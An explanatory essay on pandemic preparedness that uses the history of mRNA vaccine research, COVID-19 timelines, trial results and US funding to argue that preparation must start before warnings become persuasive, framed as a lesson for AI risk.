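# Vaccine research, ignored pandemic warnings and the case for preparing early for AI risks

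## Lead time and the two records of preparation before COVID-19

Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments, scientists and companies do before an outbreak so that vaccines, tests, equipment and plans exist when one comes. The world had been doing this work for about two decades when COVID-19 arrived. Research on other viruses helped scientists produce working vaccines within a year, but plans, stockpiles and official rehearsals mostly achieved far less, including in countries that experts had ranked as the best prepared.

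Some people now cite COVID-19 in response to those who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe because present systems could not cause one. They argue that the limits of present systems don't settle when to start preparing, since a safeguard can take longer to build than the warning lasts. Critics doubt that AI and pandemics are similar enough for the lesson to apply.

### Fast vaccines, missing masks

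A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to Baroness Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*. Hallett chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic and published her findings on vaccines in April 2026. The fastest anyone had managed before 2020 was four years, according to *The need for speed* by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit launched in 2017 to fund early work on vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) counts 326 days from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first authorisation of a vaccine by a regulator recognised as strict.

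The other record is much worse. In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for an outside review of the response, which led to *COVID-19* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The panel counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had made recommendations on pandemic preparedness, in 16 reports, since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments and international bodies never carried out most of the recommendations. When countries graded their own core capacities for WHO, they averaged 64 out of 100. The grades and rankings produced by countries and outsiders also failed to predict which countries would cope.

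The United States had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of national preparedness, though the Index found preparedness inadequate around the world. According to the online magazine Think Global Health, a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which American officials rehearsed an outbreak of a dangerous respiratory disease, had already shown that the country was nowhere near ready. When the real outbreak came, there were problems with diagnostic tests, masks, spare hospital capacity and confusion over who was in charge of what, all of which planners had raised for twenty years. The United Kingdom entered 2020 with a plan written for influenza.

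### From the first cases to the first authorisations

The dates below for December 2019 and January 2020 come from *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology the Congressional Research Service prepared for the US Congress. WHO's timeline (2020) matches it on 31 December, 11 January and 30 January. The 11 March date comes from the Independent Panel, and the dates of trials and authorisations come from CEPI. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) confirmed the 2 December date at a public hearing.

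| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Hospitals in Wuhan, China, identify cases of pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases, and WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus |
| 20 January 2020 | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, its loudest formal alarm, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
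| 11 March 2020 | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March 2020 | Moderna and CanSino Biologics begin the first human trials of COVID-19 vaccines |
| December 2020 | The UK authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on the 2nd and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine on the 30th; the US authorises Moderna's on the 18th |

The outbreak began before it was discovered. The Independent Panel records that later tests found COVID-19 in 41 patients admitted to Wuhan hospitals from 16 December 2019 onwards. Two governments also approved vaccines before December 2020. China approved one from Sinopharm on 22 July and Russia approved Sputnik V on 11 August, but both relied on data about safety and immune response, without results from the large Phase III trials that measure whether a vaccine prevents disease. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*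 (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) counts vaccinations outside trials from 8 December 2020.

### When waiting for evidence means being late

Two quantities let us compare these records and state the argument for starting early. The lead time of a preparation, L, is the time from the decision to start until people can use it. The warning time, W, is the time between the evidence that persuades decision-makers and the harm.

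1. A preparation gives full protection only if it is ready when the harm arrives.
2. Suppose that decision-makers start it on the day the evidence persuades them. It is ready L later, while the harm arrives W later.
3. If L is no longer than W, they have lost nothing by waiting. If L is longer than W, the preparation comes too late, by L − W.
4. To be on time in that case they must start at least L − W before the persuasive evidence appears, which means acting on evidence that has not yet persuaded most of the people who decide.

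In symbols, if E is the date of the persuasive evidence and S is the date preparation starts, it is on time when S + L ≤ E + W, or S ≤ E − (L − W).

The steps give the latest date on which preparation can start and still finish in time. Whether to start at all depends on how likely the harm is, what the preparation costs and how well it would work. Without those estimates, the argument would justify preparing for every imaginable disaster in which L exceeds W, and there are too many of those for anyone to pay to prepare for them all.

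Face masks are a good example because there is a real figure for L. The Independent Panel reports that in early February 2020 the head of WHO warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. This example uses 11 March as the date of the harm. That date is a convention, since hospitals filled at different times in different places, but many governments first acted in earnest in March. The table shows what happens to a buyer who orders on the day they find the evidence convincing, for three possible dates.

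| Evidence that persuades | W (days to 11 March) | Masks arrive (L of 4 to 6 months) | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public notice, 31 December | 71 | 30 April to 30 June | 50 to 111 |
| WHO's emergency declaration, 30 January | 41 | 30 May to 30 July | 80 to 141 |
| WHO's use of the word "pandemic", 11 March | 0 | 11 July to 11 September | 122 to 184 |

A government that ordered masks at the first notice from Wuhan would still have been at least seven weeks late. With an L of four months, it would have had to order by 11 November 2019 to have the masks by 11 March, and no hospital in Wuhan had raised an alarm by then. If its warehouse had already been full, L would have been only the few days needed for delivery by lorry, and either of the first two dates would have been early enough.

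The example makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect. The delay was four to six months when much of the world was trying to buy the same goods, and an order placed in a quiet year would have arrived sooner. Competition among buyers lengthens L in an emergency, and by April 2020 governments were making the delays worse, with 75 countries restricting exports of medical supplies and medicines.

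W can vary, as L can, because it is defined in terms of persuasion. All governments could read the declaration of 30 January, but most did little for weeks, and the Independent Panel called February "a lost month". The Panel attributed the delay partly to a failure to grasp the threat and partly to a judgement that, while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" would cost less than acting. Several east and south-east Asian governments that had experienced SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2003, acted sooner on much the same information. Their past experience had given them a longer W.

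### How earlier research shortens what remains

Vaccines show that people can also close the gap by doing part of the work before anyone knows which emergency is coming. Let P be the part of L that people have completed when the emergency starts, so the time remaining is L − P. For a COVID-19 vaccine built from nothing, the low end of Hallett's range gives an L of ten years, or about 3,650 days. The actual time remaining was 326 days, less than a tenth of that.

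Earlier research accounts for only part of the difference. CEPI also points to cooperation, faster reviews, and funding that let companies run stages in parallel and manufacture before they had results. Phase III trials, for instance, took about four months for the first vaccines that strict regulators approved, compared with the usual 26 to 48 months. The contribution of research is easiest to see at the beginning. Work on related coronaviruses had taught scientists how to stabilise the spike protein on the virus's surface in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna had an mRNA method that it could adapt to a new virus, and safety and animal data from earlier projects. It produced its first batches 42 days after the genome was published and began dosing volunteers on day 65 (CEPI gives 63, but its own dates are 65 days apart).

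The vaccines were still late by the strict test in step 3. The genome came 60 days before 11 March, so the 326-day remainder ran 266 days over. The world had recorded about 1.6 million deaths by the time of the British authorisation. But a pandemic does its harm over years, so help that arrives partway through can still prevent many deaths. Watson and colleagues modelled 185 countries and territories and estimated, using officially reported deaths, that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in its first year. For harms of this kind, "too late" is a matter of degree, and a longer L allows more damage before help arrives.

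So every further cut in L has value of its own. CEPI estimates that developers who combined the best practices of 2020 could get a vaccine authorised in roughly 250 to 300 days, if the new virus had a known relative and a suitable vaccine method already existed. Its longer-term goal is 100 days, made up of about five weeks to adapt a vaccine already developed against a related virus, eight weeks of testing and one week for emergency approval. The last step would require regulators to accept evidence of an immune response before they had evidence of protection, at first only for the people at highest risk, so part of the time saved would come from a different standard of proof.

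Meeting that goal for COVID-19 would have saved a further 8.3 million lives, according to Imperial College London modelling presented in CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024). CEPI campaigns for the goal and has an interest in a large number, and the estimate depends on fast delivery of the vaccine as well as fast development. Still, it is hard to doubt that a faster vaccine would have saved lives. A hundred days from the genome's release was 20 April 2020, more than seven months before the first authorisation, though still forty days after 11 March.

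### Two sorts of warning

A long-range warning is a prediction, made years ahead, that a kind of disaster is likely, without specifying its date or exact form. American experts had been issuing such warnings about new infectious diseases since the 1990s. In 2016 an international commission on health risks proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, and compared this with possible pandemic losses of more than $6 trillion over the century. An immediate warning is evidence that a particular disaster has begun or is weeks away. The notices from Wuhan were immediate warnings. So was the plea by the head of WHO, who told governments "We have a window of opportunity" on 4 February 2020, when there were 176 known cases outside China.

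Much of the trouble comes from the difference between immediate and long-range warnings. Immediate warnings are specific enough to persuade at least some people, but they leave only weeks to act. That is enough time to trace contacts, open a stockpile or start a trial whose design is already on file, but not to build a mask factory or work out how to stabilise a viral protein. Only a long-range warning comes early enough for those, and it is the easiest kind to put off because it has no date and there are no victims yet.

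To act on a long-range warning, people need to judge that some event of a certain kind is likely and that the same preparation would work for many events of that kind, but they don't need to predict the exact event. In 2016 the US government awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop mRNA vaccines against Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. Before the pandemic, CEPI had committed up to $19 million to a University of Oxford vaccine method for use against Nipah, Lassa fever and MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. COVID-19 did not exist when this money was committed, but both methods were later used in COVID-19 vaccines because their developers could aim them at a new virus by changing one component.

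Governments can also choose too narrow a class of threat to prepare for, as they did when they planned for influenza. SARS gave false reassurance in a different way, because patients became infectious only some days after they fell ill, so screening and isolation could stop it. The Independent Panel notes that expert observers understood at the time that a fast-moving virus able to spread without symptoms would be far harder to contain. They could not predict which virus it would be or what year it would appear, but governments could have prepared for it without knowing either.

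## The research that made mRNA vaccines possible

Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one, and manufacturers have to grow or purify that material separately for each disease. An mRNA vaccine instead contains instructions that the recipient's cells use to make one viral protein. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is the molecule that carries a gene's sequence to the parts of the cell that build proteins. It is a chain made up of four chemical letters (A, C, G and U), and cells make protein from it for a while and then break it down.

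In the COVID-19 vaccines, the protein is the spike, which the coronavirus uses to attach to cells and enter them. A nurse injects tiny particles of fat containing the mRNA into a muscle. Muscle cells are not very efficient at making the spike, according to *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* (Morais, Adachi and Yu, 2021), and researchers believe the particles act mainly in the lymph nodes. Dendritic cells there take up the mRNA, make the spike and display it to the immune system's T cells and B cells, which can then respond faster if the virus arrives.

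Manufacturers copy the mRNA from a DNA template in a reaction that takes days or weeks and works the same way for almost any sequence. For a new virus, developers have to change only the sequence, which makes mRNA a platform technology.

Around 1990, researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. But for years few people thought mRNA would lead to medicines. Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead (2021) recall in *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases* that it began as "a scepticism-inducing idea". The body reacts to foreign mRNA as it does to an infection. Enzymes quickly destroy the molecule, and it can't easily get through a cell's outer membrane. Another problem for a coronavirus vaccine is that the virus's spike protein changes shape.

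In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) name four inventions essential to the vaccines: modified mRNA, lipid nanoparticles, the prefusion form of the spike protein, and methods for using RNA vaccines safely in people. Different groups worked on them for different reasons, and the work took decades.

### Modified mRNA

Cells have sensors that detect the RNA of invading viruses, and mRNA made in a laboratory also sets them off. Two of these sensors respond to RNA that is rich in the letter U (uridine). The reaction causes inflammation in the patient. It also makes the cell slow its protein production and cut up RNA, so the dose yields less of the intended protein.

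Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found the solution in 2005, after more than a decade of work. They replaced uridine with pseudouridine, a variant that has the same atoms in a slightly different arrangement and is common in human cells. Pseudouridine still pairs with the letter A, so the cell builds the same protein, but the sensors react much less. In 2008 they and their colleagues reported from experiments in mice that the change also made mRNA more stable and increased the amount of protein cells made from it.

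Researchers later added a small chemical group to pseudouridine, producing N1-methylpseudouridine, which worked even better in human cells and in mice. Developers used it in experimental Zika vaccines in 2017. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna then replaced every uridine in their COVID-19 vaccines with it.

The Nobel Assembly (2023) gave Karikó and Weissman the prize in medicine for this work, but its value for vaccines was less obvious when they did it. Some researchers argued that unmodified mRNA would make a better vaccine because the inflammation would act as an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Karikó's group suggested in 2008 that a vaccine with modified mRNA would need a separate adjuvant. The fat particles now appear to serve as the adjuvant, though nobody designed them to.

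The main American funder of this kind of basic research was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Lalani and colleagues found that NIH grants directly related to any of the four inventions totalled less than $1 million a year up to 2001, when Karikó and Weissman were already at work, and more than $10 million in 2019. The German government also funded research on making and modifying mRNA, and from the late 1990s it funded Özlem Türeci and Uğur Şahin, who later founded BioNTech.

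### Lipid nanoparticles

Enzymes in the body's tissues quickly destroy naked mRNA. Its negative charge also makes it hard for the mRNA to cross a membrane, and mRNA that does get into a cell can stay trapped in a small compartment where the cell can't make protein from it. A lipid nanoparticle protects the mRNA on the way and carries it into the cell.

Scientists discovered liposomes, hollow bubbles of fat, in the 1960s and first put mRNA into them in 1978. Researchers then improved them by giving the fat a positive charge, so that it would hold on to the negatively charged RNA. Nature's *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) credits the biochemist Philip Felgner with developing these liposomes, which Robert Malone then used in his mRNA experiments. Pieter Cullis and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia led the work that turned liposomes into modern nanoparticles, and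 the Canadian government provided much of the money. Manufacturers today make the particles by mixing four kinds of lipid in the presence of ethanol under tightly controlled conditions.

Most of this effort was aimed at delivering drugs. The first big success was patisiran, which regulators approved in 2018, less than two years before the pandemic. It contains a short piece of RNA that switches off a gene, and it gave developers good reason to think that the same sort of particle could carry other kinds of RNA.

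Before then, even specialists in mRNA vaccines had not all settled on lipids. CureVac, a German company, had commonly used a carrier based on protamine, a protein, but changed to lipid nanoparticles for its COVID-19 vaccine. *The Importance of RNA-Based Vaccines in the Fight against COVID-19* suggests that it probably changed because vaccines with lipids produced protective antibodies after an ordinary injection into muscle, while the protamine vaccines had only done so with needle-free injectors.

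### The shape of the spike

The work on the spike began with research on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in babies. A vaccine against RSV failed in 1966, and scientists took more than forty years to work out what a better one should look like.

RSV and coronaviruses both use a fusion protein to enter cells. Once the protein has attached to a cell, it refolds, pushes one end into the cell's membrane and pulls the membranes of the virus and the cell together. An antibody has to bind before this happens to stop the infection, so it needs to recognise the protein's earlier, prefusion shape. But the protein is unstable in that shape. A vaccine that contains the postfusion shape will lead the immune system to make many antibodies that bind too late to help.

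In 2013 researchers identified the prefusion form of the RSV protein and saw that it was the better target. Barney Graham had led this research, first at Vanderbilt University and from 2000 at the NIH. He worked with Kizzmekia Corbett at the NIH, Jason McLellan at the University of Texas and Andrew Ward at the Scripps Institute. Researchers then asked whether other viruses had the same weakness, and in 2016 found the prefusion structure of the spike of HKU1, a coronavirus that infects humans.

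A vaccine also needs to hold the protein in the right shape. Pallesen, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, did this for MERS by changing two of the spike's building blocks to proline, an amino acid made stiff by a ring in its structure. They placed the two prolines at a bend that has to straighten when the protein refolds, and the stiffness keeps the bend in place.

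The two changes made cells produce far more of the protein and gave the copies a more uniform shape. The stabilised spike also drew a strong antibody response. A later review, *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, describes the antibodies as more potent than those against the natural spike and effective against a broader range of MERS strains. The same changes also worked in the spikes of other coronaviruses, which mattered most in 2020.

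Within weeks of the start of the pandemic, scientists characterised the prefusion spike of the COVID-19 virus, using the two-proline design to hold it in that shape. Vaccine developers already knew where to put the prolines, at positions 986 and 987 in the new spike. In an mRNA vaccine, this means changing two three-letter codons in the sequence. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both made the change, and Johnson & Johnson and Novavax made it in other types of vaccine. *Proscan*, a paper on designing proteins with proline, reports that most approved COVID-19 vaccines contain it.

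The NIH paid for much of this research and did some of it in its own laboratories. Three of its scientists, Graham, Corbett and John Mascola, were among the inventors on early patent filings for Moderna's vaccine. The company later disputed how important the scientists' work had been.

### The first human trials

The fourth invention was more a body of experience from human trials than a single discovery. Researchers tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, but the first human trial, of CureVac's rabies vaccine, didn't come until 2013. Moderna followed in 2015 with an influenza vaccine. Both were Phase I trials, which test a vaccine in a small number of volunteers for side effects and an immune response but can't show whether it prevents disease.

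The money for the rabies vaccine came from the US Department of Defense. Its research agency, DARPA, started investing in vaccines made from genetic material in 2011, under a programme to protect soldiers from infectious diseases. Over the following years DARPA funded CureVac and Moderna, and the department also paid for research on mRNA vaccines against chikungunya, Zika and HIV. Lalani and colleagues think DARPA's decision to invest also mattered because it showed others that the US government considered the technology worth backing. In 2016 DARPA began a second programme, the Pandemic Prevention Platform, which quickly developed antibody treatments against influenza, Zika and MERS. DARPA turned that work towards COVID-19 in early 2020.

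The other early backer was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which the US government created in 2006 to develop vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. In 2016, BARDA awarded Moderna funding for a Zika vaccine, which covered laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing capacity.

These dates suggest the world was lucky with the timing. If COVID-19 had appeared at the end of 2012, developers would have had modified mRNA and fairly good lipid particles, but no human trial of an mRNA vaccine, no picture of a prefusion coronavirus spike and no known way to stabilise one.

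### What was the modification worth?

It's hard to measure how much each of these inventions contributed, since the successful mRNA vaccines used all of them. But CureVac's vaccine, which didn't use modified nucleosides, did much worse in a large trial.

*Efficacy and safety of the CVnCoV SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine candidate* (Kremsner, Ahuad Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 39,680 adults in ten countries in Europe and Latin America to two doses of the vaccine or a saltwater placebo. Starting 15 days after the second dose, the researchers counted 83 cases of symptomatic COVID-19 in 1,735 person-years in the vaccine group and 145 cases in 1,570 person-years in the placebo group. The vaccine reduced the rate from 9.2 to 4.8 cases per hundred person-years, or by 48.2%, with a wide confidence interval of 31.0% to 61.4%. It was more effective against moderate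 and severe disease, at 70.7%.

| | CureVac | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uridine in the mRNA | Ordinary | Modified | Modified |
| Spike | Prefusion, two prolines | Prefusion, two prolines | Prefusion, two prolines |
| mRNA per dose | 12 micrograms | 30 micrograms | 100 micrograms |
| Efficacy against symptomatic disease | 48% | 95% | 94% |

CureVac's vaccine also used practically the same lipid particle as Pfizer–BioNTech's, so the nucleosides were nearly the only difference between the two vaccines. Morais and colleagues concluded that the modification could account for the striking difference in results. There are other explanations, though. CureVac's was that more variants of the virus were present in its trial.

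Only 3% of the cases in CureVac's trial came from the original strain, according to New Atlas' *Once-promising mRNA COVID-19 vaccine disappoints with final trial data*. But variants alone probably can't explain the vaccine's low efficacy. In June 2021, Scientific American's *CureVac COVID Vaccine Letdown Spotlights mRNA Design Challenges* described studies in which Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine gave about 92% protection against symptomatic disease from the Alpha variant in the UK and about 75% against Beta in Qatar. CureVac reported, in a filing reproduced by CapEdge, that its own vaccine's efficacy among adults under 61 was similar against Alpha, Gamma and Lambda, so no single one of those three had lowered the average.

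The dose is a more serious difficulty, because CureVac gave less than half as much mRNA as Pfizer–BioNTech and about an eighth as much as Moderna. Peter Kremsner, who led the trial, thought the low dose was the cause. The company had tested doses of up to 20 micrograms, but the higher ones gave too many people severe headaches, fatigue and chills.

This makes the dose an unusual confounder. If unmodified mRNA causes more inflammation, and inflammation kept the dose low, then the missing modification weakened the vaccine partly by limiting the dose. *Immunogenicity and innate immunity to high-dose and repeated vaccination of modified mRNA* (Engstrand, Joas and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that unmodified mRNA causes more inflammation. In macaques, 160 micrograms of unmodified mRNA produced more of the inflammatory signal interferon-alpha than 400 or 800 micrograms of modified mRNA.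 Something else could still have caused CureVac's side effects, such as impurities or mRNA that had broken down in storage.

CureVac's next vaccine adds a further complication. Gebre, Rauch and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*, compared it with the old one in macaques, with six animals per group. Both vaccines used unmodified mRNA, the same dose and the same lipid composition, but in the new one CureVac had redesigned the stretches of mRNA on either side of the spike's instructions. These stretches affect how much protein a cell makes. A week after the second dose, the median level of virus-blocking antibodies was 15,827 with the new vaccine and 55 with the old one. The new vaccine did about as well as 30 micrograms of Pfizer–BioNTech's. If the results in monkeys carry over to people, part of CureVac's failure may have come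 from the poor design of these stretches rather than from the unmodified nucleosides.

CureVac then tested modified and unmodified versions of the improved design in people. In January 2023 it announced that it had chosen modified mRNA for its COVID-19 and influenza vaccines. It released figures only for the modified candidates, so outsiders could not tell how large the advantage was, but the company had spent years promoting unmodified mRNA and had good reason to keep using it if it could.

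The modification probably explains much of the gap between 48% and 95%, but nobody knows how much. The episode also shows why a funder might support more than one company. In the 2010s DARPA funded mRNA vaccines at two companies, and the one that reached human trials first later had the weaker COVID-19 vaccine.

### What the US government spent

Lalani and colleagues tried to add up the American public money behind all four inventions by working backwards from the finished vaccines. They used published histories and 121 patents, 88 from an earlier analysis of mRNA vaccine patents and 33 on the prefusion spike, to list 205 researchers. They then found 4,627 articles by these researchers and, through them, 2,676 separate NIH grants.

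Two authors scored each grant independently. A grant received one point if one of the 205 researchers led it, and another if its title or summary mentioned one of the four inventions or COVID-19. The authors then read the summaries of the grants with two points to check their relevance, and a third author settled disagreements. This left 34 grants that they judged directly related. They looked up BARDA and Defense Department contracts separately and converted all amounts to 2022 dollars.

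| Funder | Spending, 1985–2019 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $148 million (44%) | The 2016 award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine |
| NIH | $116 million (35%) | $89 million for basic and translational science, $27 million for clinical trials |
| Defense Department | $72 million (21%) | DARPA's support for vaccine development and trials at CureVac and Moderna |
| Total | $337 million | |

Government funding for this research and development averaged less than $10 million a year over the 35 years before 2020. BARDA and the Defense Department provided about two thirds of it, all from 2011 onwards. From January 2020 to March 2022 the government spent another $31.6 billion, mainly on buying doses. The earlier funding made up about 1% of the $31.9 billion total.

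Lalani and colleagues call the $337 million conservative. They left out another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, that met only one of the two conditions. Nobody read the summaries of those grants, so the full $5.9 billion should not be added to the total. The team also could not get usable data from the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic science in American universities. Other researchers with looser search terms have reached higher figures, including $943 million of NIH spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020. Lalani and colleagues use their findings to argue that the public deserves cheaper vaccines in return for its money. A higher figure would have helped that argument, which makes their low one easier to trust as a minimum.

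The study covers only US government funding, so it leaves out Canada's support for lipid nanoparticles, Germany's support for mRNA, charitable money such as the Gates Foundation's, and all spending by drug companies and their investors. The authors believe that Moderna and BioNTech invested a lot, but the companies have not disclosed how much.

A more basic problem with treating $337 million as the price of being prepared is that the study counts only research that led to successful vaccines. In 1995 or 2010, nobody could have funded only that research, because nobody knew which lines would succeed. The study cites one estimate that the NIH spent $17.2 billion on all vaccine technologies before 2020, and another that HIV vaccine research cost $15 billion, most of it from the US government. The HIV research has had repeated setbacks and has not produced an HIV vaccine, though it did help lay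 the groundwork for the COVID-19 vaccines. A fair price for preparation would include some of the cost of the failures, which could make it many times higher.

### Money for other purposes

Few of the people who did or funded this research were preparing for a pandemic. In the 1970s, Phillip Sharp and his colleagues at MIT discovered how cells cut and join RNA while studying a virus to learn about tumours. None of them was thinking about mRNA vaccines, according to the MIT Koch Institute's *The Long History of Rapid Vaccine Development*. Karikó's group wanted to use mRNA to replace missing proteins as well as to make vaccines. The nanoparticles came from research on drug delivery, and the prefusion work came from research on a childhood disease that returns every winter.

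Later funding was more closely tied to emergencies. BARDA exists to prepare for them, although its Zika award was a response to an epidemic that had already begun. DARPA wanted to protect troops from diseases they might encounter abroad, and its 2016 programme for antibody treatments had the word "pandemic" in its name. The MERS research came closest to preparation for COVID-19, since it dealt with a dangerous coronavirus that had recently jumped to humans. Funders generally supported the discoveries out of curiosity or for ordinary medical purposes, and agencies concerned with defence and epidemics helped turn them into products.

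The long-range warnings therefore deserve only limited credit, since most of the research would probably have gone ahead without them. A government that had funded only projects whose titles mentioned pandemics would have missed the work on modified mRNA, lipid nanoparticles and the prefusion shape of the RSV protein.

### The vaccines nobody finished

Preparation that depended on interest in coronaviruses was much less reliable. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, several groups began work on vaccines. At least two candidates, one from China and one from the NIH, reached small trials in people. But the disease had disappeared, so researchers could not test whether the vaccines protected people, and there were no customers. None of the candidates went on to a large trial.

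A Houston group led by the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez continued for longer. Hotez told a committee of the US Congress in March 2020 that the group had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people. He had a stake in this account because he had wanted the funding, and nobody knows whether the vaccine would have protected against COVID-19, which is caused by a related but different virus. But a trial would have provided data on the safety of a coronavirus vaccine in humans several years before anyone urgently needed them.

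The laboratory research did not stop in the same way. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that the NIH spent $700 million on coronavirus research and development after the SARS outbreak. But the work of turning promising candidates into tested vaccines lapsed. That work costs more, and scientists and companies have less to gain from it once the outbreak is over.

MERS has been treated similarly, although it never went away. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, a paper from February 2026, reports 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths since 2012. There was still no approved MERS vaccine at that time, although a large part of the world's population had received COVID-19 vaccines that used the two-proline spike design scientists first developed for MERS.

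## How vaccines were ready within a year, and what earlier research contributed

Moderna and the NIH built their vaccine, mRNA-1273, on all four of the inventions behind mRNA vaccines, and the dates of nearly every stage are public. The US authorised it 342 days after the virus's genome was published, sixteen days after the UK authorised Pfizer–BioNTech's vaccine. The last column of the table is a judgement about what shortened each stage most.

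| Stage | Date in 2020 | Days since genome | What saved the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design finished | 13 January | 2 | Earlier research |
| First batch shipped for trials | 24 February | 44 | Earlier research, an existing plant and quick money from CEPI |
| Phase I begins | 16 March | 65 | Earlier research |
| Phase II begins | 29 May | 139 | Money spent in 2020 |
| Phase III begins | 27 July | 198 | Money spent in 2020 |
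| Phase III results | 16 and 30 November | 310 and 324 | High infection rates and a very large trial |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 342 | Fast review |

### From the genome to the first volunteer

Scientists at the NIH adapted a design from their earlier work on the SARS virus to fit the new coronavirus's spike protein. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes how Barney Graham of the NIH and Hamilton Bennett of Moderna agreed to treat the new virus as a test of how fast they could respond to a real pandemic. Bennett had run Moderna's Zika programme, which produced a vaccine in ten months, a company record at the time.

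Designing a vaccine in two days is less impressive than it sounds, because any method that starts from a genetic sequence allows it. The American company Inovio designed a DNA vaccine three hours after receiving the sequence, according to a timeline by Make Medicines Affordable, and CEPI gave the company up to $9 million. No major regulator ever authorised that vaccine.

Moderna finished its first clinical batch on 7 February and, after quality tests, shipped it on 24 February, according to Gigafact. The company's often quoted "42 days" is the time from the finished design on 13 January to this shipment. CEPI paid for the batch, according to a company announcement reproduced in Pipeline Review's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*.

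The Phase I trial compared doses of 25, 100 and 250 micrograms in 45 healthy adults. According to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*, higher doses produced more antibodies, but the highest also caused more side effects. Moderna chose 100 micrograms. The trial began before the usual animal studies were complete. The NIH (2020) announced on 5 August that results in mice had been published, by which time the Phase III trial was already under way. Publication lags behind results, so the researchers knew more at each point than the public did. Still, a company without Moderna's earlier safety data would probably have had to wait longer.

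### Paying before the results

A company developing a vaccine normally waits for the results of each phase before starting the next, because most candidates fail and each phase costs more than the last. In 2020 governments took over much of the financial risk. They paid for later trials while earlier ones were still running, and for factories and doses that would have been wasted if the vaccine failed.

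For Moderna this began on 16 April, when BARDA awarded it up to $483 million, according to a timeline by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm behind the company. On 1 May Moderna announced a manufacturing agreement with the Swiss company Lonza. It enrolled 600 people in Phase II while Phase I volunteers were still under observation, and started Phase III less than two weeks after the NIH's *Experimental COVID-19 vaccine safe, generates immune response* (2020) reported interim Phase I results.

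The US government brought this spending together in Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020. The programme aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021 and backed six candidates, two using each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used mRNA, Johnson & Johnson and Oxford–AstraZeneca used harmless carrier viruses, and Novavax and Sanofi–GSK used purified protein. Only the two mRNA vaccines and Johnson & Johnson's had been authorised in the US by the end of February 2021.

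Lalani and colleagues found that Moderna received $10.8 billion from the US government up to March 2022, including $8.8 billion for doses. BARDA spent almost $1.8 billion on Moderna's clinical trials, and the NIH spent a further $490 million on trials of mRNA vaccines. Pfizer–BioNTech finished first even though Pfizer took no American money for development. Pfizer did have an advance order from the US government, and BioNTech received $445 million from Germany. A rich company with a guaranteed buyer could evidently fund its own trials at this speed, but Moderna probably could not, because it had never sold a product.

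The overlap put money at risk but did not make the Phase III trial smaller. The American regulator also required a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose before it would consider authorisation. But extra funding could not produce several years of safety data within one year.

Paying early did not end the shortage of doses either. By 31 January 2021 manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses in the US, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. That was about a fifth of Warp Speed's original target.

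### Why Phase III took four months

A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups, so its length depends on how common the disease is. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo, and the company planned its final analysis after 151 cases.

The trial finished sooner because COVID-19 was spreading widely. In the published results, symptomatic COVID-19 occurred at a rate of 56.5 cases per 1,000 person-years in the placebo group and 3.3 in the vaccine group. With 15,000 people in each group, that gives about 850 and 50 cases a year, or 900 in total. At that rate, it takes about two months to reach 151 cases, counting from when volunteers have had both doses and time to respond to them. If infections had been a tenth as common, it would have taken about 20 months.

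Moderna had planned a first look at its trial data after 53 cases, but the American epidemic grew so quickly in the autumn that there were 95 by the time the independent monitors met. Of these, 90 were in the placebo group. By 30 November there were 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group, which gave an efficacy of 94.1%.

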